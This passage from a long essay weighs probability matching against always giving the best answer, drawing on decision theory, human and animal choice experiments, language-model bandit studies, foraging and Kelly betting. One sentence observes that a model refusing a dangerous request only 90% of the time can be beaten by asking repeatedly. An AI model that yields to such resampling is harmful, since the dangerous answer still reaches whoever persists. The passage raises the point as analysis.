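Yudkowsky allows two exceptions: opponents who would exploit a predictable method, and cases where using all the available knowledge takes more effort than it is worth. *The Power of Noise*, a reply from 2014, accepts the proof but argues that the exceptions are broader, because software has to work on inputs whose distribution its designers do not know. A program that relies on a particular distribution may fail when someone reuses it elsewhere, and randomness can protect it against unforeseen patterns. This is relevant to language models, which developers deploy to many different populations. But the argument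 is about unknown probabilities, so it gives no reason to match shares that the developers know.

### Unequal stakes

One objection to always giving A is that the minority may care more. If the 30 people gain three times as much from getting B as the 70 do from getting A, always giving B does more good, by 90 units to 70. Matching yields 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90 = 76. This is better than majority rule, which may explain some of matching's appeal, but much worse than always giving B.

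If the 30 who prefer B care only twice as much as the 70 who prefer A, always giving A yields 70, always giving B yields 60, and matching yields 67. The best answer switches from A to B when each member of the minority gains more than 7/3 times as much as each member of the majority. Matching does as well as the best fixed answer only at exactly 7/3, where every policy yields 70. Unequal stakes are therefore a reason to reject majority rule, but they don't by themselves justify matching.

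*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students badly. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units. Per 100 users, the losses total 80 units and the gains total 400, so the chatbot should always mention the grant, whereas a matching chatbot would leave it out 80% of the time.

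The remedy is to measure how much people gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to numerical utilities by least squares would recover the average utility of each answer. Neither comparisons nor first choices guarantee this. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), the option with the highest total utility is not the best one for any single query, so a system that matched the shares of first choices would never select it. Standard RLHF also selects a different option.

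### Answering without a memory

Icard accepts the proof for an ideal agent but shows that it can fail for an agent with limited memory. For example, a coin might land heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. After each toss, an agent guesses which kind of coin it is, but it can remember only its current guess. The best fixed rule is to guess 99% until the first tail and 90% forever after. After 100 tosses this rule is right about 68% of the time, and after 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly produced a tail by then. An agent that instead switches back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 3% after each head is right about 77% of the time, however long the series. An agent that could count the tails would do better than either.

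Icard's other example is closer to the problem of repeated answers. A driver will pass 35 stop signs. Driving through one without stopping carries a 10% risk of a 20-unit fine. Stopping K times causes 1.1^K units of wear, so each stop adds more wear than the last. A driver who can count should stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of 27.1 units. For a driver who remembers nothing, the expected cost is 28.1 units if he always stops and 71 if he never does. If he instead drives through each sign with a probability of 0.1, his expected cost is 27.4 units, which gives him most of the saving over always stopping that he would get from being able to count.

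A language model can usually remember the conversation it is in, so it can plan to vary its suggestions to one user, but it usually can't plan this way across separate conversations. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, point out that many copies of the same agent can count as one agent with an imperfect memory, since no copy knows what the others know. Their example is a system that recommends content on many phones and cannot communicate with them during the day. Randomizing on each phone is more informative than showing everyone the same content, which teaches the system little about what else they might like.

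Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, explain why the proof doesn't apply when an agent faces the same decision more than once without knowing it. The probability of an action then enters the calculation more than once, so expected utility is a polynomial in that probability instead of a straight line, and it can be highest at a probability between 0 and 1.

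An AI system's lack of shared memory across conversations matters only if the value of one answer depends on the others. When a model recommends coffee or tea, one person's drink doesn't affect anyone else's, so a model that could see all its other conversations would still recommend the drink with the higher expected utility. A model without that memory therefore has no reason to randomize to make up for it.

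In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2020) discusses a different case, a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too crowded. If 100 people ask a model where to go and the bar comfortably holds 60, giving everyone the same answer either overfills the bar or leaves it empty. Sending each person there with a probability a little under 0.6 works better. That probability depends on the size of the bar and would be much the same if 90 of the 100 people preferred the bar to staying at home. A shared count of the people already sent would work better than chance, because the model could then send exactly 60. Even without a shared count, the developers could split users by the last digit of their account numbers.

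### Opponents who predict the answer

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a player's method can beat any predictable sequence of moves. Choosing each move with a probability of one third limits the opponent to winning a third of the rounds. Yudkowsky accepts this case but attributes the benefit to the opponent losing information it could have exploited, not to any cleverness in the random play.

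Yudkowsky's third post in the series, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, argues that there is a hidden opponent in a learning method that closely resembles matching. The method combines the predictions of several "experts", which may be simple programs, and halves an expert's weight each time it is wrong. One version makes the prediction with more weight behind it. The other makes each prediction with probability equal to its share of the weight. If there are 16 experts and the best one makes 100 mistakes, the first version makes at most about 251 mistakes, while the second is expected to make at most about 145.

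The random version has the better numbers, but they are guarantees for the worst case. In that case, the environment can choose each outcome to defeat the deterministic version's prediction, but it cannot foresee the random version's draw. If it could see the random numbers in advance, the better guarantee would fail. Yudkowsky therefore expects the deterministic version to do better on most real problems, where nothing is trying to defeat it. For example, people do not change their minds about coffee or tea to make a model's prediction wrong.

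AI systems do sometimes face real opponents, who can find them unusually easy to predict. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) studies agents that can simulate one another, as they might if their source code were available. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) shows that the effect of simulation depends on what it reveals. For example, if a robot plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing uniformly at random, an opponent who learns only its probabilities gains no advantage, but one who can also predict the outcome of the random draw wins every time.

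The system's protection therefore comes from secrecy, and Zollman argues that secrecy does not require randomness. In a simplified poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analyzed in 1949, a player can decide in advance which low cards to bluff on. The card then determines whether the player bluffs, but the opponent cannot see it and so cannot predict the bluff.

When randomness does help against an opponent, the payoffs determine the best probabilities, which need not resemble anyone's preference shares. Randomness can also help an attacker. If a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer.

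### The price of preferring a coin toss

Zollman surveys the main justifications for choosing by chance and finds that most share a problem. Someone who strictly prefers a coin toss to one of the options in it will be disappointed if the coin selects that option, and would rather not see the result or would like to toss again. This cannot happen in standard decision theory, where people toss coins only between options they consider equally good.

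One justification starts from imprecise probabilities. Suppose the only information a system has is that between 40% and 80% of people prefer A, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Always giving A could satisfy as few as 40 people in 100, and always giving B as few as 20. Tossing a fair coin for each person satisfies 50 on average, whatever the true share is. The same rule can support a coin toss when someone cannot weigh two values against each other. In Zollman's example, a traveler torn between a career and time with family might toss a coin to avoid neglecting either completely. In both cases the rule leads to a 50/50 split, which is the same as matching only if opinion is evenly divided.

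The disappointment is less serious for a system with millions of users than for one traveler. Once the traveler learns which flight the toss selected, the toss no longer protects them. The system tosses a separate coin for each user, so about half get each answer, and the guarantee holds across the population. But a single user can still be disappointed and ask the model to try again, which amounts to another toss.

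Other justifications depend on attitudes to risk. In Lara Buchak's theory, people may give good or bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Zollman constructs a case in which someone who enjoys risk does best by randomizing between two gambles, choosing one with a probability of about 0.517, a number that comes from the person's taste for risk and the gambles' payoffs. It is also hard to see why a developer should adopt a taste for risk on behalf of the people who use its model.

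Fairness is a more promising reason. A parent who cannot attend both a daughter's softball game and a son's concert may toss a coin to give them equal chances. One child still loses, and can ask for another toss because the result is unequal. *The Power of Noise* gives an example of a lottery from which both sides can expect to gain. A seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object, each side gains $50 on average. Matching also divides something indivisible into chances of getting it, but the majority gives up part of its chance without payment, so the minority would need some claim to that part. Still, fairness is the only justification in Zollman's survey that could lead to exactly 70/30, if each of the 100 people is entitled to an equal chance of deciding the answer.

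Zollman finds forgetting the strongest justification, at least among those that do not involve other people's choices, but it also has a drawback. Suppose a professor driving home must turn after the second of two identical barns, but cannot remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early 0, and driving past both barns 1. Always turning yields 0 and never turning yields 1, while turning with a probability of 1/4 at each barn yields 9/8. Yet when she reaches a barn, she can calculate a 3/7 chance that it is the second one, so turning at once seems to be worth 9/7, and she is tempted to abandon her plan. This is less of a problem for a language model whose developers fix its answer probabilities in training, although a model that reasons about its own choice could have the same problem.

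### The premises of the argument

The case for always giving one answer rests on five premises, and an argument for matching has to deny at least one of them.

- Gains add up linearly. Satisfying 70 people is worth 70 times as much as satisfying one, and no loss is so large that it destroys what came before.
- The system knows the relevant probabilities. It can estimate the shares, and its reward model correctly ranks the answers. If it is uncertain, giving a less popular answer may provide information or protect against a serious mistake.
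- The reward for an answer does not depend on how often the system gives it. This fails for crowded bars, and for food sources that run out and refill.
- The system gives one answer and cannot find out who is asking.
- Only total satisfaction counts. The total may include how much each person cares, but it takes no account of who gains and who loses.

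## Why people and animals match

Psychologists have known since at least the early 1950s that many people match when they predict random events, even when each correct guess earns money. Foraging animals also divide their effort between food sources in proportion to what they get from each. These habits don't by themselves show that an AI system should match, because matching helps in some situations and hurts in others. People who match in prediction experiments usually guess correctly less often than they could, while animals often get more food by dividing their effort, because a food source yields less per visit the more they use it.

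### How people guess

The guessing game with two lamps is a repeated binary-choice experiment, in which a participant guesses, sees the outcome and guesses again, usually hundreds of times. If the two events happen on 70% and 30% of trials, in random order, matching produces on average 12 fewer correct guesses per 100 than always guessing the more common event.

Early studies reported averages close to matching, but these averages don't show that individuals match. If two fifths of a group always name an event that occurs 70% of the time and the rest guess at random, the group names it 70% of the time although nobody in it is matching. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, say that typically some people match while others maximize.

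*A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice* (Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy, 2002) tested whether people would stop matching if they had large payments, regular feedback and long practice. After every 50 trials, participants learned how often they had been right and how often the best strategy would have been right. The researchers counted people as maximizers if they chose the better option at least 50 times in a row. Six of 16 people did so in an experiment with 300 trials, and 8 of 12 did in one with 1,800 trials.

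Shanks and colleagues concluded that payment, feedback and practice all help, and that the results support rational choice theory. Koehler and James were more struck by how long people took to settle on the best strategy. A third of the participants in the longer experiment never did, even though they were told every 50 trials how well that strategy would have done.

In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) had participants choose either between two shapes that paid on 70% and 30% of trials or among three that paid on 70%, 15% and 15%. A correct choice earned two cents. The researchers classified each person by their last 60 choices, allowing for chance variation.

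| Task | Maximizing | Between matching and maximizing | Matching or choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, 240 trials | 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Three shapes, 240 trials | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Two shapes, 480 trials | 13 of 39 | 8 of 39 | 18 of 39 |
| Three shapes, 480 trials | 26 of 39 | 6 of 39 | 7 of 39 |

People maximized more in the task that looks harder. Money doesn't seem to explain the difference. With two shapes, a maximizer could expect to earn only about 58 cents more than a matcher over 240 trials. The results were much the same in another version, where participants could correct a wrong choice and still collect the reward, so matching cost them no money.

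### Why people match

One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. Someone who had worked out the sequence would predict each event as often as it happened, so people trying out patterns tend to predict events in roughly the right proportions. With three shapes there are more patterns to consider, and Saldana and colleagues suggest that people give up sooner and choose the most frequent shape.

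In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) tested whether this search for patterns can help. They gave people a random sequence, identified the matchers and the maximizers, and then introduced a real pattern without telling them. The matchers were more likely than the maximizers to find it.

A computer simulation shows how such a habit could evolve. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, bred populations of 100 simulated animals, each with a small neural network, over 1,000 generations, selecting those that best predicted a repeating string of zeros and ones. When the string was short enough for the network to learn, the animals predicted it almost perfectly but matched when the researchers shuffled it. When the string was too long to learn, the animals always chose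 the more frequent digit, so they did better on shuffled sequences than the animals that had evolved on short strings.

The more frequent digit made up two thirds of each sequence, so always guessing it gave an accuracy of 2/3. Finding the pattern raised accuracy to 1, while matching on a shuffled sequence lowered it to 5/9. The possible gain is three times the possible loss, so someone who looks for patterns and matches when there is none will be more accurate on average than someone who always guesses the more frequent digit, if more than a quarter of sequences have a pattern they can find.

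Koehler and James point out that people looking for a pattern don't have to match. They could predict the more frequent event every time while they watch for a pattern, since they see the outcome either way. Koehler and James also found matching where no search was possible. In one of their experiments, some people saw 40 marbles drawn one at a time, and others heard only the totals, 30 green and 10 red. Some then predicted 20 further draws one by one, and others stated how many times they would guess each color. Matching was equally common in all the groups.

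One explanation is that people use a forecast of the totals as a plan for their guesses. Told that a die has seven green faces and three red ones, people expect seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. That is a good forecast, but they then guess green seven times and red three times. James and Koehler (2011) tested this explanation in *Banking on a Bad Bet* by making the ten events seem less like a single series. When people predicted the same game ten times, 38% matched exactly and 44% always chose the likelier outcome. When they predicted ten different games with the same 70/30 odds, only 3% matched exactly and 70% always chose the likelier outcome.

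Many matchers also change their minds when someone describes the alternative. In another of the pair's experiments, participants guessed which cup in each of ten pairs hid a dollar coin. Afterwards, over 40% of those who had matched said that always choosing the more likely color would earn more on average. It seems they had failed to think of this strategy rather than rejected it.

Matching can also come from a simple habit. Gaissmaier and Schooler found that some matchers were following a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a guess that was right and changing one that was wrong. In one experiment, these matchers had low working memory capacity. With two lamps, the rule means always naming the lamp that lit last. If the left lamp lights on 70% of trials, a person following the rule names it 70% of the time, without counting how often each lamp lights.

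An evolutionary explanation holds that matching helped whole populations survive risks that struck everyone at once. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, looked for evidence of this by analyzing 75 people's choices in a 200-trial game. On each trial, participants guessed whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear, and one of the two appeared 70% of the time. A correct guess earned everyone two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess earned nothing in one group and one dollar in the other. The theory predicts matching in the first group and maximizing in the second.

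The first group did mix their guesses more (p = 0.022). Ordinary incentives should have made them mix less, since a wrong guess cost them twice as much. But neither group behaved exactly as predicted. The median participant was right 129 times, about the number expected from naming the more frequent picture 86% of the time. Matching would give about 116 correct guesses and maximizing about 140.

The game also supports the idea that people search for patterns. Although the order was random, 44% of participants said they had found a pattern, and those people mixed their guesses more. So did people who had taken a class in probability or statistics.

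Several of these explanations can be true at once, because different people match for different reasons. The evidence is strongest for mistaken expectations about the whole series, though pattern search and simple habits account for some cases. The evolutionary account has less direct support. Saldana and colleagues question how relevant it is to tasks like these, and it doesn't by itself explain why people match less when there are three options.

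### Baboons

Evidence from baboons counts against the idea that matching is a default shared by many species. Saldana and colleagues gave the shape task to 20 Guinea baboons, which earned pellets of dry wheat and completed 2,400 trials in each condition. At first the baboons' choices resembled matching, but by the second block of 240 trials they had switched to maximizing, and they did so equally with two shapes and with three.

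Most of the baboons stopped maximizing in a version of the task that let them correct a wrong choice and still get the pellet. Only 2 of 13 maximized at the end, and most of the others kept touching the same place on the screen whichever shape was there. Saldana and colleagues infer that maximizing takes some effort, though less than searching for patterns.

### Language models

Language models mostly favor one option in similar tasks. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), models from three companies chose between two planets, one that yielded gold on 75% of visits and one that yielded it on 25%. Each model played 200 games of 100 choices in each setting. With sampling settings that allowed almost no randomness, DeepSeek chose the better planet 95% of the time, GPT-4.1 96% and Gemini-2.5 98%.

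These figures may overstate how well the models choose, because the models tended to pick X on the first trial anyway, and X was the better planet. Under the same settings, when both planets yielded gold on 25% of visits, each model still chose one planet at least 80% of the time in at least 90% of games. This looks more like persistence than calculating which planet was better. The most random settings lowered Gemini-2.5's share of good choices to 65%, but the model also began to give invalid answers.

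*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports a different habit in models that made 100 choices in each of several tasks. On average, 78% to 91% of their choices fit a rule of following the most recent outcome, a much stronger tendency than people showed. A model that applied this rule to the two lamps would match. Whether a model appears to match or maximize may therefore depend on the task.

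Models also have trouble mixing when someone asks them to. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to give one of two answers with a stated probability. Their responses were close to a step function, so an answer with a requested probability slightly above one half appeared almost every time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, at nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. None of them reliably produced the requested frequencies unaided, and showing them their earlier choices did not solve the problem. Access to a random-number generator improved the results sharply. A developer therefore could not rely on an instruction alone to make a model give answer A 70% of the time.

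Averages can mislead for models as they do for people. In one of Foster's games, the best strategy was to choose each option half the time, but the model Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. It still chose each option 50% of the time on average, because Foster had listed each one first in half of the prompts.

### Herrnstein's pigeons

Lo and colleagues treat the matching law as another name for probability matching, but the law comes from a different kind of experiment, in which pigeons could get more reward by dividing their choices.

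In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein trained three hungry pigeons to peck at two keys. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, in which a timer ran for an irregular interval and the next peck on that key then gave the pigeon four seconds' access to grain. The reward stayed available until the pigeon collected it. Herrnstein varied the average intervals, but the two keys together always offered about 40 rewards an hour. For example, one condition used three minutes on both keys, and another used 1.8 minutes on one key and nine minutes on the other.

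The pigeons' pecks followed the formula

P_A / (P_A + P_B) = R_A / (R_A + R_B)

where P_A and P_B are the numbers of pecks on the two keys, and R_A and R_B are the numbers of rewards the pigeon got from them. The largest departure was about 8%. Herrnstein did not think the pigeons were comparing the keys. If a pigeon pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food it gets there, the formula follows automatically.

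The close fit depended on a 1.5-second delay after each switch between keys, during which a pigeon could get no food. Without this delay, two of the pigeons gave 50% and 56% of their pecks to a key that supplied about 66% of the rewards.

### Rewards that wait

A simplified version of the schedule shows why an animal can collect more rewards by dividing its choices between two options, A and B. At the start of each step, a reward appears at A with probability 0.2 and at B with probability 0.1, unless one is already waiting there. The animal then chooses A or B and collects the reward if there is one. An animal that always chooses A averages 0.2 rewards per step and never collects the reward waiting at B.

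Suppose instead that it chooses A with probability q on every step. After it collects a reward from A, the next one takes five steps to appear on average. Counting from the step on which the reward appears, the animal takes 1/q steps on average to choose A again. That step belongs to both counts, so the animal gets a reward from A every 4 + 1/q steps, which is a rate of

q / (1 + 4q)

The same reasoning gives the rate from B:

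(1 − q) / (1 + 9(1 − q))

At the best q, a little more probability would add the same reward at either source. The gain per unit of probability is 1/(1 + 4q)² at A and 1/(1 + 9(1 − q))² at B. These are equal when 4q = 9(1 − q), so the best q is 9/13, or about 69%. The animal then gets 9/49 of a reward per step from A and 4/49 from B. The total is about 0.265, about a third more than from always choosing A. A supplies nine of every thirteen rewards and receives nine of every thirteen choices, so the best policy satisfies the matching law exactly.

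The exact proportion matters little, however, because most of the gain comes from visiting B at all. An animal gets about 0.257 rewards per step whether it chooses A 50% or 85% of the time.

An animal that can keep track of time can also get this gain without randomizing, by choosing whichever source is more likely to have a reward waiting. Just after a visit to B, the probability of a reward at A is 0.36, because A has had two steps to produce one, so the animal chooses A. On the next step A is still slightly better, at 0.20 to 0.19. On the step after that, B is better, at 0.271 to 0.20. The animal therefore repeats the sequence A, A, B and gets 0.277 rewards per step, more than the best random policy. Although it maximizes on every step, it makes 67% of its choices at A and gets 67% of its rewards there.

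### When the matching law leads to losses

An animal obeys the matching law if it gets the same average reward per choice from each source it uses. To get the most food, it should instead equalize the reward that one more choice would add at each source. The two conditions coincide in the example above because, at both sources, one more choice adds the square of the average reward. On other schedules, an animal can meet one condition without meeting the other.

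Suppose A's rewards no longer stay available until the animal collects them. A now gives a reward with probability 0.2 each time the animal chooses it, and B works as before. The table compares the random policies.

| Schedule | Matching while using both sources | Reward per step | Best random policy | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards wait at A and B | A 69% of the time | 0.265 | A 69% of the time | 0.265 |
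| Rewards wait only at B | A 56% of the time | 0.200 | A 86% of the time | 0.234 |
| Rewards wait at neither | Impossible | none | Always A | 0.200 |

When rewards wait only at B, the matching animal visits B so often that each visit is worth just 0.2, the same as a visit to A. It therefore gets no more reward than if it had always chosen A. When rewards wait at neither source, A always yields more reward per choice than B, so an animal can satisfy the matching law only by choosing the same source every time. Always choosing B satisfies the law but yields half as much reward as always choosing A.

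Rats can learn to maximize when uncollected rewards do not carry over to later trials. In *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm*, Lavan, McDonald and colleagues (2011) let four rats choose between two drinking spouts that delivered sugar solution on 70% and 30% of trials. After 800 to 1,400 trials, all four chose the better spout more than 95% of the time. Lavan and colleagues note that the best behavior would have been close to matching if uncollected rewards had stayed available.

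One proposed mechanism for the matching law is melioration, in which an animal keeps shifting its choices towards the source that currently gives more reward per choice. It stops when the average reward per choice is equal at both sources or when it has abandoned one of them. This works well when rewards at both sources remain available until collected, but it can also lead to the worst available outcome.

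Suppose x is the share of recent choices that went to A. A pays 6 − 4x units and B pays 4 − 4x, so A always pays two units more on the next choice. But each choice of A lowers later payments from both options. Always choosing A eventually yields 2 units per choice, while always choosing B yields 4. Melioration leads to A. *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (Tunney and Shanks, 2002) studied people in a task with this structure, where the option that paid more on any one trial paid less overall. An AI system that learns only from immediate reactions could make the same mistake, for instance by choosing suggestions that please a user now but make every later suggestion less welcome.

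### Sharing food with competitors

A food source can also lose value because other animals are using it. Suppose ten foragers can move freely between two patches, one yielding 70 units of food a day and the other 30, and share the food at each patch equally. If all ten go to the richer patch, each gets 7 units and the 30 units at the poorer patch go uneaten. A forager that moved to the poorer patch would have all 30 to itself.

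When seven foragers are at the richer patch and three are at the poorer one, each gets 10 units and has no reason to move. A forager that left the richer patch would get 7.5, and one that joined it would get 8.75. Ecologists call this arrangement the ideal free distribution. It is "ideal" because the foragers know what each patch yields, and "free" because nothing prevents them from moving.

In *Deconstructing law of effect*, Gallistel says that animals, including people, have a robust tendency to divide their foraging effort in proportion to income. Some researchers have suggested that people match in laboratory games because they are adapted to competitive foraging. That habit doesn't help with the lamps, because the left lamp lights just as often no matter how many people bet on it.

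The 7 to 3 split describes the group and doesn't require any forager to mix its choices, since seven could always go to the richer patch and three always to the other. If each of the ten chose the richer patch independently with probability 0.7, exactly seven would go there only 27% of the time.

This split also doesn't produce more total food than other splits that use both patches. With five foragers at each patch, the group still eats all 100 units, but those at the richer patch get 14 each and the others get 6. Matching the yields makes the shares equal, whereas the pigeons benefited from a larger total.

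### When an assistant should spread its recommendations

The same reasoning applies to an AI system whose recommendations lower the value of what it recommends. Even for a single user, a favorite restaurant may be less appealing the night after a visit and regain its appeal over the following week, much as a reward builds up at an unvisited source. An assistant that remembers recent visits can time its suggestions, as the animal that repeats A, A, B times its choices.

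When many users get the same advice, the problem is crowding. For example, 1,000 drivers might ask the same assistant for the fastest way into a city. The highway takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it, and the back road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers. Each driver would choose the highway if both roads were empty. If the assistant sends everyone there, the trip takes 30 minutes. If it sends 750 drivers to the highway and 250 to the back road, everyone arrives in 25 minutes.

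Preference shares would be a poor guide here because all 1,000 drivers prefer an empty highway to an empty back road, so an assistant that matched those preferences would send everyone to the highway. The right split depends on how quickly each road fills up, just as it depends on capacity in Zollman's crowded bar. The assistant can reach that split by counting drivers instead of choosing at random.

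The assistant still has to choose its goal. The 750/250 split equalizes travel times, so no driver could save time by ignoring the advice. Sending 625 drivers to the highway and 375 to the back road gives the lowest average time, about 24.4 minutes. But then the highway takes 22.5 minutes and the back road 27.5, so drivers on the back road would save time by switching.

Crowding matters only if the assistant advises enough people to affect the outcome. If it has ten users among the 1,000 drivers and the highway is faster by several minutes, it should send all ten there. Many questions, such as whether to drink coffee or tea, involve no crowding, however many people ask.

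## Bet-hedging and risks that strike everyone at once

Crowding gives a group a reason to spread its choices because an option is worth less to each member as more choose it. Even without crowding, a group may do better by spreading out if a single event could ruin everyone who made the same choice. Biologists call this bet-hedging. It lowers the average return but keeps any one event from destroying a whole lineage. Under some assumptions, the best hedge is to match probabilities exactly.

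### Nesting in the valley or on the plateau

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) describes animals that must choose where to nest. The weather is sunny with 75% probability, and in sunny weather a nest in the valley produces three offspring and a nest on the plateau produces none. When it rains, the valley floods, so valley nests produce none and plateau nests produce three. All the animals in a generation experience the same weather.

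Each animal lives for one generation and chooses the valley with probability f. It reproduces without a mate, and its offspring inherit the same f. The animals cannot forecast the weather or learn from it.

In a large population with the same f, a share f of the animals nest in the valley. The population is therefore multiplied by 3f after sun and by 3(1 − f) after rain. Since 75% of generations are sunny in the long run, its typical growth factor per generation is

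3 × f^0.75 × (1 − f)^0.25

Brennan and Lo work with the logarithm of this factor, which is the expected logarithm of the average number of offspring:

μ(f) = E[ln(f x_a + (1 − f) x_b)] = ln 3 + 0.75 ln f + 0.25 ln(1 − f)

Here x_a and x_b are the numbers of offspring from a valley nest and a plateau nest. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.75. The animals whose numbers grow fastest therefore choose the valley with probability 0.75, which is also the probability of sun.

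Brennan and Lo also simulated five types of animal over 25 generations, starting with ten of each.

| f | Average offspring per animal | Typical growth factor | Animals after 25 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 61,131 |
| 0.75 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 1.56 | 7,203,495 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

Always choosing the valley produces the most offspring on average, but the whole population dies the first time it rains. In the simulation, it first rained in generation 14. Just before that, almost 16 million animals always chose the valley and only 31,149 matched. The chance of 13 sunny generations in a row is only about 2%.

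The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of matching over f = 0.9. After 25 generations, there were 24 times as many animals with f = 0.75 as with f = 0.9, but the growth factors imply a typical ratio of about 10. Luck accounts for part of the difference between the two populations, because the types cannot all have had the same weather. In generation 7, the f = 0.9 population shrank by 70% while the f = 1 population tripled.

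The average outcome is very different from the typical one. Across all possible sequences of weather, the population that always chooses the valley would average about 6.4 billion after 25 generations, and the matching population about 67 million. But the larger average comes entirely from the case where it never rains in those 25 generations, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,300.

### When it is better not to hedge

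If each nest's weather is independent of the others', about 75% of valley nests in a large population succeed in every generation. A population that always chooses the valley then grows by a factor of 2.25 per generation, while one that matches grows by a factor of only 1.875. Brennan and Lo prove that when risks are independent, the fastest-growing type always makes the choice with the highest average number of offspring. The theory therefore gives no reason to match in a guessing game where each person's outcome is separate. Lo and colleagues suggest, however, that people may carry over preferences that formed under shared risks.

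Hedging also depends on how bad the wrong choice is. Suppose all the animals share the same weather again, but a nest in the wrong place produces one offspring instead of none. The typical growth factor is then (1 + 2f)^0.75 × (3 − 2f)^0.25. It is highest at f = 1, where it is 2.28, compared with 2.20 for matching. More generally, if the valley is the right choice with probability p, and a right choice produces w offspring and a wrong one l, the best policy is

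f = (p × w − (1 − p) × l) / (w − l)

or f = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a 75% chance of sun and three offspring from a right choice, the best f is 0.75 if a wrong choice produces none, 0.85 if it produces half an offspring on average, and 1 if it produces one. Hedging is therefore worthwhile only if a right choice produces more than three times as many offspring as a wrong one. With a 70% chance of sun, the threshold is 7/3.

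Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, give a condition that also covers cases where the two choices are not mirror images. Let r₁ be the number of offspring from a valley nest divided by the number from a plateau nest when it is sunny, and r₂ the same ratio when it rains. Mixing is best if the average of this ratio and the average of its inverse are both greater than 1. The best proportion is then

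f = p/(1 − r₂) + (1 − p)/(1 − r₁)

This equals p only if p × r₂/(1 − r₂) = (1 − p)/(r₁ − 1). The original nest example meets this condition because the wrong choice leaves no offspring. The condition also holds in a case where valley nests produce four offspring in the sun and one in the rain, while plateau nests produce one in the sun and ten in the rain. With most other numbers, the best strategy is a different mixture or no mixture, so exact matching is a special case even when everyone shares the same risk. But if each choice does far worse than the other in its bad weather, the best mixture is close to matching.

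These results describe large populations over many generations. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* reports that increasing the number of competing types favored risk-taking in simulations of finite populations.

Hedging does not require randomness either. In *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014) describe an island where people choose between farming and mining, and where success at each depends on the weather and the terrain. Someone whose success at farming depends on weather and terrain in the right balance can farm every time and leave as many descendants as someone who randomizes between the two occupations. A lineage's success depends on how much it stands to lose from each kind of bad luck, whether it randomizes or always farms.

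### Kelly's gambler

The same mathematics applies to a gambler who reinvests all winnings. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how such a gambler should divide a stake among the possible outcomes of an event. Suppose outcome i has probability p_i, and a winning bet on it returns α_i dollars for each dollar staked. If the gambler puts a fraction f_i of the money on each outcome and outcome i occurs, the total is multiplied by f_i × α_i. The growth rate is the expected logarithm of this factor:

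Σ p_i ln(f_i α_i) = Σ p_i ln f_i + Σ p_i ln α_i

The gambler controls only the first sum. As with the nests, p_i/f_i must be the same for every outcome at the maximum. Since the fractions add up to one, f_i = p_i. Any other division lowers the growth rate by the KL divergence of the gambler's fractions from the true probabilities.

For example, if an outcome has a 70% chance and bets pay even money, the gambler puts 70% of the money on it and 30% against it. The bets partly cancel, so this is the same as betting 40% on the likelier outcome and keeping the rest. The money typically grows by about 8.6% per bet. Betting everything on the likelier outcome would increase the money by 40% per bet on average, but the first loss would leave the gambler with nothing.

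The best fractions to bet don't depend on the odds, but only if the bookmaker takes no cut, because the gambler can then hold money back by placing bets that cancel. If the bookmaker takes a cut, canceling bets lose money, and the gambler should keep some cash aside. *Probability matching and Kelly betting* analyzes the case of a gambler who can bet on only one outcome. With a 75% chance of winning five dollars for each dollar staked, the best bet is 70% of the gambler's money. As the payout rises, the best fraction approaches 75% but never reaches it.

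Kelly also explains when the rule does not apply. If the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. His gains then add up instead of multiplying, and a loss one week doesn't reduce what he can bet the next.

### Whether growth is the right goal

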